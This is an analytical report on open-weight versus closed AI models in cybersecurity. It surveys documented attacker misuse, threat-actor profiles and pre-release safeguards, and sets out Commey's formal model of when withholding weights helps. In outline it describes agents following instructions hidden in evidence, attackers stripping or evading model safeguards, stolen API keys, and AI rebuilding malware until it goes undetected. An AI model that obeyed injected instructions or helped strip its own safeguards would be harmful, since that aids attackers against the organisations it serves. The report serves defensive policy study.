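An agent that can read logs, cancel passwords and disconnect machines could do serious damage if it made a mistake or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in the evidence. Tim Hudson, president of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, calls such failures "engineering defects at the action boundary". *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026) quotes his remedies: identity checks, minimal permissions, limits on outgoing traffic and on the speed of actions, controls on what may run, and logs that people can verify afterwards. Hudson says that no rule about who may have the weights would fix these defects.

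Hudson is right that an organisation's own agents need the same limits whether the model is open or closed. The intruder at Hugging Face got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software processing it, and choosing a different model would not have fixed them. But good controls at one company do not protect less careful companies, so his argument does not settle whether releasing a powerful model makes attacks worse overall.

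### Preparing before an incident

Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics at SANS, recommends learning to use both local and commercial models and choosing between them for each job. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, she says running a model locally protects privacy, costs less on large volumes of data and avoids providers' content restrictions and rate limits. She repeats Hugging Face's advice to have a local model tested and ready in advance. Her course teaches local models, so she has a stake in the subject, but she also says the leading closed models are usually the best available.

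A team that follows this advice could prepare in five steps:

1. **Test the model on past incidents.** Choose two or three whose full story the team already knows, give the model the original logs, and compare its timeline with the real one. Count the events it missed, the events it invented, its refusals and the hours people spent checking. Run each test several times, and put a closed model through the same tests.
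2. **Isolate it.** Put the model on a separate network with no route to the internet, and use different administrator accounts from the rest of the company. Otherwise an intruder who controls the main network may be able to read or alter the investigation.
3. **Limit what it can do.** Give the agent a read-only copy of the evidence and no working passwords. A person should approve any step that changes a live system.
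4. **Keep logs.** Record every prompt, tool request and answer, along with the exact version of the model, so that someone else can check how the team reached its conclusions. These records will contain stolen passwords too, and need the same protection as the evidence.
5. **Rehearse the switch.** Once or twice a year, cut off the usual closed model without warning and time how long the team takes to get its first useful answer from the fallback.

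theCUBE Research adds that a team should build its tools so that it can replace the model by changing a setting and repeating the tests. A small organisation can do most of this with a model it rents by the token, using old logs whose passwords no longer work. It would then know before an attack whether the model is any help, and could decide in advance which data it is willing to send to the host.

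## What is known about misuse of open models

Attackers can download the same open-weight models as a hospital's defenders and run them just as privately on rented servers. Neither group is subject to a model provider's decisions.

Suppose someone finds after a model's release that it can break into hospital networks when given a better harness. The owner of a closed model could tighten its filters the same day or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model could not change the copies on other people's machines or find out who had removed the safeguards.

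### What a developer gives up

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They warned about the loss of safeguards and monitoring, and also that people can train an open model further to make it better at a harmful task, or study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

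Deleting a dangerous model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face stops many casual users, but not a determined attacker who finds another copy. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but people without it can use a version someone else has altered. An update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cited research that found numerous open-weight models retrained to do harmful tasks or ignore their safeguards.

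The clearest large-scale misuse of open models so far is in making child sexual abuse material, not in hacking. According to the same update, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated material of this kind. People evidently seek out open models for purposes that hosted services try to block.

Closed models' safeguards also fail. In tests described in the update, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past them about half the time. But a closed model's provider can notice those attempts and respond, while an attacker with a private copy of an open model can keep trying indefinitely.

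### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one compromised machine to others on the same network (lateral movement).

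Most of these users therefore wanted help preparing an attack, but more of them were starting to use Claude during one. On a scale Anthropic devised, the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The scale measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

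Other reports describe individual operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on break-ins Google investigated and on misuse of its own Gemini models. Evidence about open models comes mainly from security companies. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) summarises research by the Taiwanese company TeamT5, and Deepwatch describes a single campaign.

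| Attackers | Model | What AI contributed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, many in Ukraine | Claude (closed) | Ran phishing, rewrote malware that security products had detected, and sorted stolen data | Anthropic |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment | Claude (closed), partly through stolen accounts | Found leaked credentials, explored victims' systems and extracted data | Anthropic |
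| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Claude (closed) | Searched network devices for unknown flaws, and produced over a dozen possible ones in a month | Anthropic |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | Claude (closed), through stolen accounts | Helped develop an exploit that worked on at least four websites | Anthropic |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | Helped find and exploit an unknown flaw | Google |
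| Chinese state-affiliated groups | DeepSeek and other open-weight models | Did routine reconnaissance and helped write malware | TeamT5 |
| Suspected Chinese state operators attacking Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight), with Anthropic's Claude Code | DeepSeek planned the work, and Claude Code ran the commands | Deepwatch |

In the Russian case, AI made malware detection less useful to defenders. Once defenders can recognise an intruder's malware, the intruder normally has to spend time replacing it. This group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools, then rebuilt the detected ones until the products no longer recognised them. In July, Microsoft had described the same group's method of attacking hotel guests' devices, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

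The ShinyHunters cases show how AI can speed up an attack. In one case, the attackers went from a stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The attackers often did not understand the systems they had broken into and let Claude handle the details.

Google found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop, the first such case it had found. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This one bypassed a second login check, though the attackers still needed a valid password. Google reported the flaw to the maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

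TeamT5 found that the Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI. This does not show that AI caused the increase, because the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so some of the groups may never have downloaded the weights. But if the finding is right, skilled attackers were already getting useful work from open models by August.

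Claude Code is Anthropic's harness, and users can connect it to other companies' models, so the operators in Deepwatch's case may have used it without using a Claude model. The case is therefore not clear evidence that an open model and a closed one were misused together.

Attackers have also automated more of their work. In February, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human help. By July, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cited JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had performed entirely by itself. The paper does not name the model. It also reviewed abuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and concluded that attackers mostly used AI to work faster and rarely for new kinds of attack.

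Nobody has reliably measured how many more attacks AI has caused. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI probably played a secondary part in the growth of data theft between 2024 and 2025. They also noted that better detection can make attacks seem more frequent. Their evidence predates most of the cases in the table, so AI's share may have grown since.

### Why most known cases involve closed models

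Four of the seven cases in the table involve only closed models, but this is weak evidence about which models attackers prefer. A provider such as Anthropic can read what a suspicious account asked its model to do, ban the account and publish what it found. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, the model's developer has no record of those requests. Investigators usually learn which model the attacker used only if they recover the attacker's files or settings.

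Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 100 use open ones. If providers publish 30 of the closed-model cases, and investigators can identify the model in only 5 of the open-model cases, closed models will account for 86% of the public record, though only half the attackers used them. These numbers are invented, but the public record clearly overstates closed models' share of misuse.

Investigators on the victim's side have had trouble identifying which model attackers used. Google was highly confident that AI had helped with the zero-day exploit because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but neither clue identified the model. TeamT5's researchers also could not always tell which model a group had used, according to OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*.

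Providers' reports may also miss the most careful attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that these attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Providers then report only some of the cases they find. Anthropic describes its September cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

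Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM 5.2 to ignore its safeguards. These discussions show interest within days of the model's release, but they are much weaker evidence of misuse than a successful attack would be.

The public record therefore supports the claim that attackers misuse closed models extensively. It cannot show that they misuse open models less.

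### Which attackers gain most from a release

How much a new model helps depends on what the attacker already has. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes:

- skill with AI models
- knowledge of the field, such as hacking
- organisation
- equipment and other existing resources
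- money
- time

Each attribute has four or five levels. For example, AI skill ranges from writing prompts, through running a model and building agents, to altering the weights and inventing new methods. Zhang wants developers to choose a profile before they test a model, so that readers know which kind of attacker the results apply to.

The money levels roughly indicate who could run a large open model privately. The last column below assumes a rented server with eight H200 GPUs, enough to run GLM 5.2, at November's median price of $36.88 an hour.

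| Attacker's budget | Zhang's example of what it could pay for | Time on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | A consumer subscription to a leading model | Up to 27 hours |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Basic malware packages | About 1 day to 8 weeks |
| $50,000 to $1 million | A group of GPUs for retraining an open model | About 8 weeks to 3 years |
| $1 million to $10 million | A large ransomware group's campaigns | More than 3 years |
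| Over $10 million | Training a leading model from scratch | Cost is no obstacle |

Some attackers use their victims' computing resources instead of paying for their own. SecurityBrief US described an intruder who broke into a company's cloud account, set up AI tools there and requested more graphics hardware to keep them running.

#### States

A single open release probably changes least for state hacking groups, which have skilled staff, money, time and many other ways to get similar help. A well-funded state can host a model itself or train its own. An open release still gives its hackers a cheap tool that no foreign company can monitor or switch off, and it can free experts from routine work.

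#### Organised crime

Zhang gives the example of a criminal group with five members, $50,000 to $1 million, and up to a week for an operation. The members can build software around a model but know little about their targets, and Zhang thinks AI would help them most by filling that gap.

A week on the server would cost this group about $6,200, which it could easily afford. It has the skill to use the model but could not train one. If it depends on a hosted service, a ban can interrupt an attack or expose its plans. Groups like this one probably gain the most from a strong open release.

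#### Low-skilled individuals

A person with little money or skill would struggle to run a large model, and until recently would not have achieved much with one. Before Kimi K3 came out, Lawfare wrote that open models were speeding up experts' attacks but could not carry out a whole campaign on request.

The best closed models already make technical skill less important. Among Anthropic's banned accounts, the correlation between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The French-speaking activist obtained about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. If open models become equally good at running an attack with little guidance, unskilled attackers could gain more from a release than criminals who already know how to hack. The unskilled attackers would still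 need hardware, or a host that did not monitor them closely.

### Do attackers have good enough alternatives?

Alliance members reply that attackers also misuse closed models and already have other tools. The *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) by TrendAI, an alliance member, supports the second claim. It found that state-aligned attackers used AI in more stages of their intrusions during the first half of 2026, and that China-aligned groups had used it to improve exploits.

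Researchers test this reply using marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A new open model adds little risk if every likely attacker can already get equivalent help. Some attackers do misuse closed models, but this does not show that every likely attacker can get equivalent help. Those who succeeded may have had to steal accounts, disguise their requests or accept weaker answers, and others may have failed.

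Attackers have gone to some trouble to use closed models. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model. Google found that attackers used automated sign-ups and intermediary services to get anonymous access to premium models. Even tools that criminals advertise as their own may depend on closed models. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, one supposedly custom criminal toolkit ran on public models such as Gemini.

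This evidence supports both sides. It confirms NVIDIA's argument that keeping weights private does not keep attackers out. But if the open models of the time had been just as useful, attackers would have had less reason to steal access to closed ones. Stolen keys do have other advantages for attackers, because the victim pays the bill and the attacker's requests look like the victim's own.

Providers' interventions also help, but they often come late. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware that used a Gemini model to work out how to operate a victim's phone. Its makers had designed it so they could replace its Gemini keys, which would have helped them recover from a ban. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks.

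Restrictions have worked better for the strongest models. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August. It could have missed some, and Amazon's researchers showed in June that Fable's safeguards were not perfect. Still, Anthropic's findings suggest that attackers could not easily use the full capabilities of the best closed models.

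The alliance's reply is therefore more convincing for less capable models. An open model no better than GLM 5.2 would add little to what attackers can do, because anyone can already download GLM 5.2. The reply is much less convincing for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched the restricted Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. These threat reports cannot show whether attackers have benefited from Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights came out in November, after the period the reports cover.

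Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large change, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose every new model makes successful attacks 5% more common than they would be with the models already available. A developer might find each increase acceptable, but after ten releases successful attacks would be 63% more common (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Developers also have to agree on what kind of attacker they are assessing. A model might save an expert a few hours but let a novice carry out an attack they couldn't have managed before. Zhang argues that without a shared description of the attacker, two developers can appear to measure the same marginal risk while starting from different baselines.

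Few companies describe the attackers they have in mind. In April 2026, Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy describes a moderately skilled hacker with undergraduate-level knowledge, and Magic's specifies a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing. NVIDIA's policy describes no particular attacker. DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models have published little on the subject. Alliance members claim that attackers have equivalent tools, which may be right for some attackers, but the members have not published the comparison needed to support the claim.

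### What developers can do before release

Because developers cannot fix copies after release, they have to reduce the danger beforehand. Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that the available methods "remain immature".

The most promising defence is to filter the training data so the model never learns certain dangerous material. In research cited in the 2026 report, filtering was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added after training. But filtering can also remove useful abilities, and developers cannot be sure of finding every dangerous passage in an enormous dataset.

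Developers can filter much of the specialised material on biological weapons out of a model's training data without harming most users. Filtering is less suited to cybersecurity because the same knowledge of programming and software flaws helps people write both exploits and patches, so removing it would also make the model less useful to defenders. Attackers can also supply missing knowledge themselves. Google saw some experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases that an AI coding agent could consult while it worked.

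Developers can also try to make a finished model resistant to tampering. One approach, unlearning, suppresses particular knowledge or abilities after training. Researchers have repeatedly reversed it with a little further training, so it may stop a casual user but probably not a capable criminal group. Other methods change how the model represents dangerous ideas internally, but skilled people can often undo those changes too.

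A developer can test for this weakness by retraining its own model for harmful tasks, as an attacker might. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high-risk capabilities. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, because it estimates what an attacker could get from the model after removing the safeguards.

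The test result still depends on how hard the developer tries. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious retraining costs $1 million to $10 million, which a state could afford but a small group could not. Someone may also build a better harness after the release. gpt-oss passed partly because it was not capable enough to cross the threshold. A model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 might well fail, and the developer would then have to keep it closed or weaken it.

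Staged release gives developers time to find problems before they lose control of the model. They can give outside testers full access first, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights last. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3. Lawfare reported that the company launched it as a hosted model in July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. British and American government researchers tested it before the weights came out.

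During the hosted stage, a provider can still watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or cancel the release. Defenders can use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, although a few weeks is too short for many organisations to install the patches. The hosted stage also helps only if the developer is willing to change its plans. Once the weights are public, the only protection left from the earlier stages is the fixes people have already made.

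Developers could make misuse easier to trace by putting a hidden identifying pattern in a model's weights. Investigators who recovered a modified copy might then be able to identify the original model, which would help correct the bias in the public record. Bengio and colleagues describe several such techniques, but nobody has yet found a way to make the patterns reliably survive modification. The patterns also wouldn't help if the attacker left no copy for investigators to recover.

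## A formal model of who gains from release

How much attackers and defenders gain from an open-weight release depends partly on what each could have used without it. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this comparison mathematically. If skilled attackers can quickly get something similar elsewhere and ordinary defenders cannot, keeping an AI model private may hold back the defenders more than the attackers.

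Commey wrote the first version of the paper in July 2026 and later revised it. Commey used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to help develop the paper. The main results are short enough to check by hand.

### Earlier theory

A similar question arose in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics replied with an argument from computer security, that publishing a weakness helps people fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that argument holds. Disclosure often works for software because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. It worked badly for door locks when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, because the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

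In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, who gains from release depends on what attackers and defenders would have known anyway, whether they can use what they learn, and how easily a fix can spread. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply published knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. The five-person criminal group described earlier is an example, since it could run a strong model but not train one.

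Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides get better at finding software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and a defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has missed:

A × (N − D) / N

If the program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe also showed that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if both use the same open-weight model.

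The idea of marginal risk comes into Commey's paper from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone assessing a release should:

1. identify the threat and the likely attackers
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence of added risk
5. consider how easily defenders could respond to it
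6. state the assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete by this standard. In their own example, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have improved so much since 2024 that this judgement needs redoing. They also said that their framework could not settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

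### Commey's groups and policies

Commey adds that weighing, and divides the people affected into three groups:

- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds an AI model. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model.
- **Opportunistic attackers** have few resources and act mainly when a capable model is easy to get.
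- **Distributed defenders** are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect their own systems.

The developer has already trained the AI model and chooses one of four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first policy, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets the weights on a fixed date. (Project Glasswing promised no such date, so it is closer to controlled access.) Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions.

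If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so a group's chance of finding one next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is exp(−λt).

Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated adversaries would get a model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Rates for separate routes add up, so a group with a rate of 0.2 a year for stealing a model and 0.5 for getting a rival's release would have a total rate of 0.7.

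### Whom withholding holds back

At Commey's rates, 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year. To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. The calculation has three steps:

1. A group that finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. The discounted value of that access is exp(−ρT)/ρ.
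2. Averaged over all possible values of T, this comes to λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).
3. That expression always increases with λ, so the group with the higher rate has more access.

Withholding therefore gives more access time to whichever group finds substitutes faster, sophisticated adversaries or defenders. With Commey's numbers, adversaries are faster and get 2.09 discounted years of access out of a possible 2.86, while defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months.

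This result is about time with a capable model and leaves out what each group does with it.

### What a release adds

A release gives a group nothing new if it already has a substitute. If an AI model adds a useful capability q, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is exp(−λt), then release adds on average:

q × exp(−λt)

The table applies Commey's rates and assumes that the AI model is equally useful to everyone and that opportunistic attackers have no substitute for it.

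| Time after the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62q | 0.70q | q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q | q |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries at every date, but opportunistic attackers, who had nothing comparable before, gain the most. In practice their gain would be somewhat below q, since some could find a substitute and many could not run a large model.

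Alliance members claim that attackers already have comparable tools, which would mean that λ is high for attackers. If so, release adds little to what those attackers can do.

Commey compares the two sides by multiplying each group's gain by the protection or harm it produces, then adding any loss from being unable to recall the weights. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated adversaries' hands, and that being unable to recall the weights causes no loss. After a year, the defenders' gain exceeds the sophisticated adversaries' by 0.11q. Release then does more good than harm only if opportunistic attackers, as a group, cause less than 11% as much harm per unit of capability as sophisticated adversaries do. Each opportunistic attacker may well be less effective, but there could be many of them.

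The comparison also changes if the AI model is more useful for attack than for defence. In Commey's baseline, the model has a value of 1.10 to sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. With those values, release helps the adversaries more for about the first seven months and the defenders more after that. Reviewers looking six months ahead could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those looking a year ahead.

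Commey gives an example in which the rates favour withholding. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, then after one year release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders.

### When a head start for defenders works

In a defender-first period, the selected defenders have to deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the period in years.

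Deployment and substitution together happen at a rate of μ + λ. The chance that at least one of them happens before the period ends is 1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ). The chance that deployment came first is μ/(μ + λ). Multiplying the two gives the chance of success:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose deployment takes six months on average (μ = 2) and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95. A six-month period then succeeds about 52% of the time. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In the third row, adversaries take five months on average to find a substitute, close to the time between Mythos 5 and the open-weight model that roughly matched it.

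| Assumptions | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, λ = 0.95 | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| Slower defenders: μ = 0.5, λ = 0.95 | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Faster adversaries: μ = 2, λ = 2.4 | 30% | 40% | 45% | 45% |

Each extension of the period helps less than the last because adversaries may find a substitute before it ends. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, even an unlimited period fails about two-thirds of the time. Faster patching would help more than a later release date.

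The formula covers one typical deployment. It leaves out patches that don't work and early copies that leak, both of which would lower the chance of success. It also omits how many organisations the selected defenders protect. In Commey's baseline, the defender-first group has 48% of the reach that defenders have after a public release, compared with 18% under controlled access.

Commey therefore recommends tying a release to results, such as tested patches and support for organisations that cannot install them alone, rather than to a date. The developer would then have to be willing to postpone the release if defenders fell behind.

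### The point at which release becomes better

As adversaries find substitutes faster, controlled access prevents less harm, while the outcome of immediate release stays the same. If harm rises in proportion to capability, there may be a single rate of substitution above which release is better than controlled access.

To find it, first work out the net cost of release if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. This includes opportunistic misuse and the loss from irrecoverable weights, minus the benefits to defenders and other users. Divide that cost by the harm sophisticated adversaries would cause if they had the AI model from the start, and call the result θ. Release becomes better when λ is above:

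ρθ / (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, which means an average wait of nearly three years. If θ is 0.9, the threshold is 3.15 a year, or an average wait of about four months. At Commey's rate of 0.95, release is better than control if θ is below 0.73.

A threshold does not always exist. If θ is 1 or more, opportunistic misuse and lasting losses are so harmful that control is better however fast adversaries find substitutes. If θ is zero or less, the other benefits of release are large enough to justify it even if adversaries have no substitutes. Participants who disagree about θ could agree on the evidence about attackers' tools and still disagree about release.

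Default safeguards can be worth keeping even though a skilled attacker can remove them. Commey assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%. Their value then depends mainly on how much opportunistic misuse there would be without them. If there would be very little, the benefit defenders lose may be greater than the harm the safeguards prevent.

### The simulations

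To compare all four policies, Commey uses a more complicated version of the model, in which larger gaps between adversaries' and defenders' capabilities cause disproportionately more harm. In an early version of the paper, Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of eleven inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges.

| Policy | Score at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best |
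|---|---|---|
| Defender-first, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 32.1% |
| Safeguarded open weights immediately | −1.112 | 43.8% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 15.9% |
| Minimally restricted open weights immediately | −1.955 | 8.2% |

Only the differences between the scores matter. The first two policies differ by only 0.045, while the median gap between the best and second-best policies across all combinations is 0.233. A modest change in the assumptions could reverse the order of the first two.

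The shares show how much of the chosen range favours each policy and are not probabilities. They depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 6.25% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 30.4% with wider ones.

Controlled access was best more often when there was more opportunistic misuse, rising from 0.8% of the combinations in the quarter with the least misuse to 38.4% in the quarter with the most. Adversary speed had a smaller effect, with controlled access best in 25.7% of the combinations in the slowest quarter and 11.4% in the fastest. Safeguarded open weights were best more often when having many independent defenders added more protection, in 27.8% of the combinations in the lowest quarter and 59.0% in the highest.

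The best defender-first period at the baseline lasts 1.72 years. This is surprisingly long because, with the baseline deployment rate of 2.5, the chance of deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute is already about 70% after one year and barely rises after that. The extra months probably help mainly by postponing opportunistic misuse and the loss of control over the weights. In the revised version, the best period is zero for most adversary rates when opportunistic misuse is low, and the maximum of two years when it is high.

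The revision varies thirteen inputs, now including the general benefits of openness and the extra loss from minimally restricted release. Commey concludes that the ranking depends as much on those benefits and on rare, lasting losses as on how fast each group finds substitutes.

### Testing the assumptions

#### Independent timing

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a rival publishes an open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day.

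Suppose such releases account for 0.60 of each group's rate, leaving 0.35 for adversaries' other routes and 0.10 for defenders'. The chance that adversaries have a substitute after a year and defenders don't then falls from 30% to 15%. The simpler results about access time and added capability do not change, because they treat each group separately. The simulations assume the two groups obtain substitutes independently, so in this case they make controlled access look worse than it should.

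How long adversaries wait may also be more predictable than a constant rate implies. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If adversaries always waited exactly five months, a six-month defender-first period with μ at 2 would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 40% in the table above.

#### All-or-nothing access

In Commey's model, a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing. In practice, a substitute can be adequate for some tasks and not others. GLM 5.2, for example, was good enough for log analysis but not for long attacks. The rates for log analysis and for finding new flaws must therefore be very different, so a release review would have to calculate them separately.

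The baseline also assumes that everyone can use publicly released weights immediately, but a hospital without suitable hardware might need months. Commey tested delays of up to nine months and found that release becomes less attractive if defenders take longer than sophisticated adversaries to start using the weights.

#### One group of defenders

A single deployment rate does not capture the large differences between organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. The paper argues that theories of offence and defence often assume defenders will respond to a growing threat, when many companies spend little on security until someone attacks them.

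If half the selected organisations deployed protection at a rate of 2.5 and half at 0.5, a six-month period would succeed for about 60% of the faster half and 18% of the slower half. An average would hide how exposed the slower half remained.

Some protection does not depend on AI models or on how developers release them. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a 2025 paper with its own formal model, finds that the chance of a breach is very sensitive to how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past their defences. Defenders can slow intruders down by locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions.

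#### Two groups of attackers

Commey puts organised criminals in the same group as states, although criminals have fewer ways to get a substitute. If a criminal group's rate were 0.3 a year, release would add 0.74q to its capability after one year, more than the 0.50q it adds for defenders. Using a single rate of 0.95 for both criminals and states would hide this. Zhang's six attributes could help a developer define more realistic groups, each with its own rate.

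#### Other developers' releases

Commey includes other developers' releases in the rates and treats them as unaffected by what any one developer does. Shevlane and Dafoe argue against this kind of reasoning, saying that researchers should disregard the likelihood that someone else will publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every developer could justify a release by saying that others would release anyway.

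In the example above, if all developers withheld their weights, the adversaries' rate would fall from 0.95 to 0.35 and their average wait would rise from about one year to nearly three. The defenders' rate would be 0.10, so they would wait much longer too, ten years on average. A single American company cannot cause this by withholding its own model, so Commey's approach is more realistic for that company's decision. Governments trying to agree on common rules would need to consider how those rules would change the rates.

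### Access for defenders without a public release

Even if defenders need a model they can run themselves, its developer does not have to publish it. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure and national incident responders could keep a tested model on their own systems while its weights stay private. A provider could also offer an emergency mode that lets an identified responder work on a specific case with fewer restrictions, in an isolated workspace with secure logs and a review afterwards.

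Either arrangement could help with refusals like those at Hugging Face, but only for organisations the developer chose. With private copies, the developer would also have to trust each recipient to protect the weights.

Developers may not choose the policy best for society. A company that sells access to a closed model benefits from keeping customers dependent on it, whether or not restricting the model makes anyone safer. Publishing weights may help a company gain users or weaken a competitor, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Commey therefore advises reviewers to assess security effects separately from the developer's commercial interests.

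### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a reliable answer would require:

1. how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
2. how long different defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
3. how long it takes to turn access into tested, working protection
4. how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would cause
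5. how much extra protection wider participation produces, and how the cost of turning capability into protection compares with the cost of turning it into attacks
6. how often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay with the defender

AISI's capability lag does not provide the first or second. It compares release dates, but an adversary might steal a model sooner, and a hospital might take a year longer to start using one. On 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house to check AI-assisted reports of software flaws and pass them to defenders. It could eventually provide evidence on the third, but the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

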